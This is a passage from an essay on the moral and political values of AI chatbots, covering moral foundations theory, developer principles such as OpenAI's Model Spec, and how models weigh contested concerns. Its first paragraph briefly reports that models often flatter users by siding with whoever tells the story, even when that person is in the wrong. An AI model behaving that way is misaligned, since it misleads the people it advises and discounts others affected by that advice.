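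A model's advice also affects people other than the user. A model that adopts a landlord's values when it advises him may give his tenants' interests little weight, so every developer adds limits, which have to come from a source other than the user's values. The model may also flatter its users. Russo and colleagues rewrote the forum posts partly because models often side with the person telling the story, even when most people think that person is in the wrong. Bruinsma and colleagues worry that a chatbot will not challenge voters' positions as a debate or a conversation with a politician can.

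A model may also misjudge a user's values. When Smith-Vaniz and colleagues told models to answer as a conservative, the models exaggerated how much conservatives care about authority. A Republican who wants help deciding whether to obey an unreasonable boss could get advice that assumes they care more about authority than they do. Asking users for their views on the matter would be safer than inferring them from a party label. Americans' preference for neutral answers over agreeable ones also suggests that many people don't want a chatbot to share their politics.

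### Holding to stated principles

A developer can instead write down what its models should value and apply those values to everyone. In the example, it might have the model treat an act as wrong only if it hurts or deceives someone, and say so to both the 60% and the 40%. The result would not depend on which country a survey covered or who was asking. People who disliked the principle could see and criticize it, which they can't do with a lean a model absorbed from its training text. Budak asks for roughly this when she says clarity about companies' value systems would help users know what they are using.

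The obvious objection is that a few unelected companies, with commercial interests of their own, would be choosing principles for people who had no part in writing them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) openly listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Public consultation could make the choice more legitimate, but the people consulted would disagree just as survey respondents do.

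General principles also leave much political disagreement unsettled. Almost everyone accepts that a model should minimize harm, but if Womick and colleagues are right, liberals and conservatives differ over who is vulnerable to it. They will therefore disagree about what the principle requires when someone asks about policing. To apply the principle, the model has to assume who is vulnerable, which a list of values does not specify.

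OpenAI's five values match some moral foundations more closely than others. Harm minimization and care correspond to the care foundation, and human agency is close to liberty. None of the five corresponds to sanctity or group loyalty. Faithfulness to human intent resembles respect for authority, but it concerns the model's obedience to people, not whether people should obey their parents or church. The requirement to follow relevant social norms may indirectly bring in some of these concerns. The list may look politically neutral to someone who thinks morality is about protecting individuals, but a religious conservative might think it leaves out half of morality.

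Developers combine these answers. OpenAI, for example, sets firm limits by principle, follows the user within them, and has asked its models to present a range of views on contested subjects. This works well for a question about tax policy but less well when people dispute whether a concern is moral at all.

### Whether the binding foundations have moral standing

The charge that models are biased against conservatives depends partly on the disputed claim that loyalty, authority and sanctity are moral concerns on a par with care and fairness. A model that gives those three little weight is missing part of morality if the claim is true, but its weighting may be sound if the claim is false.

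Haidt and Graham argued for the first view in 2007. They wrote that when conservatives explain their policies in terms of these foundations, liberals hear something like a neighbour claiming that cable television gives off "theta waves" that offend the god Thoth, and then look for a hidden motive. They describe a researcher who told a conference that affirmative action was the morally correct policy, dismissed its opponents' reasons, and listed self-serving mechanisms to explain their opposition. They also quote a leading theory by John Jost and colleagues that people embrace conservatism partly because it reduces fear and uncertainty and justifies inequality.

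Haidt and Graham replied that most societies have elaborate rules about respect for elders, loyalty to the group, food and sex. A definition of morality that excludes such rules fits educated, secular Westerners and few other people. But they also describe a man who opposes gay marriage on grounds of sanctity, and point out that his beliefs have real victims.

Jost returned to the argument in a 2014 article with Matthew Kugler and Sharareh Noorbaloochi. They found that authoritarianism, a tendency to favour obedience, conformity and punishing those who deviate, statistically accounted for conservatives' higher scores on the binding foundations. Liberals' higher scores on care and fairness were associated with a weaker preference for some groups dominating others. Higher binding scores were also associated with more hostility toward other groups and more support for discrimination, while higher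 care and fairness scores were associated with less of both. They therefore doubted that psychologists should broaden the definition of morality to include the binding foundations.

The link with authoritarianism is weaker evidence than it appears, because surveys of authoritarianism and the authority and sanctity items both cover obedience and traditional values. A close correlation could mean that authoritarianism explains the moral concern, or that both questionnaires measure the same thing and one gives it a more negative name.

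The association with discrimination is more serious because discrimination affects other people. It shows that these concerns can do damage, but they may still be moral. People have also done terrible things out of concern for victims on their own side. An average across a whole scale is a poor guide to particular cases, since someone who visits an ageing father out of duty and someone who wants to ban a minority's religion may both score high on the binding foundations.

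Part of the disagreement is about the word "moral". Haidt and Graham use it for whatever people treat as right and wrong, which plainly includes the binding foundations. Kugler and colleagues ask whether these concerns deserve the approval the word usually implies. A person could accept Haidt and Graham's description of conservatives and still share Kugler and colleagues' disapproval. No survey can settle whether that disapproval is correct, because it depends on whether anything besides the welfare and rights of individuals matters in itself.

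A model can leave that question open in much of what it writes. Suppose a woman who has lost her faith asks whether she should still go to church with her parents at Easter. An answer based only on harm and autonomy would be that the choice is hers. A better answer would add that many people believe she owes her parents this respect, and that she may believe it too. The model can mention this duty without taking a position on how much it matters, but it has to take one if she then asks for a straight answer.
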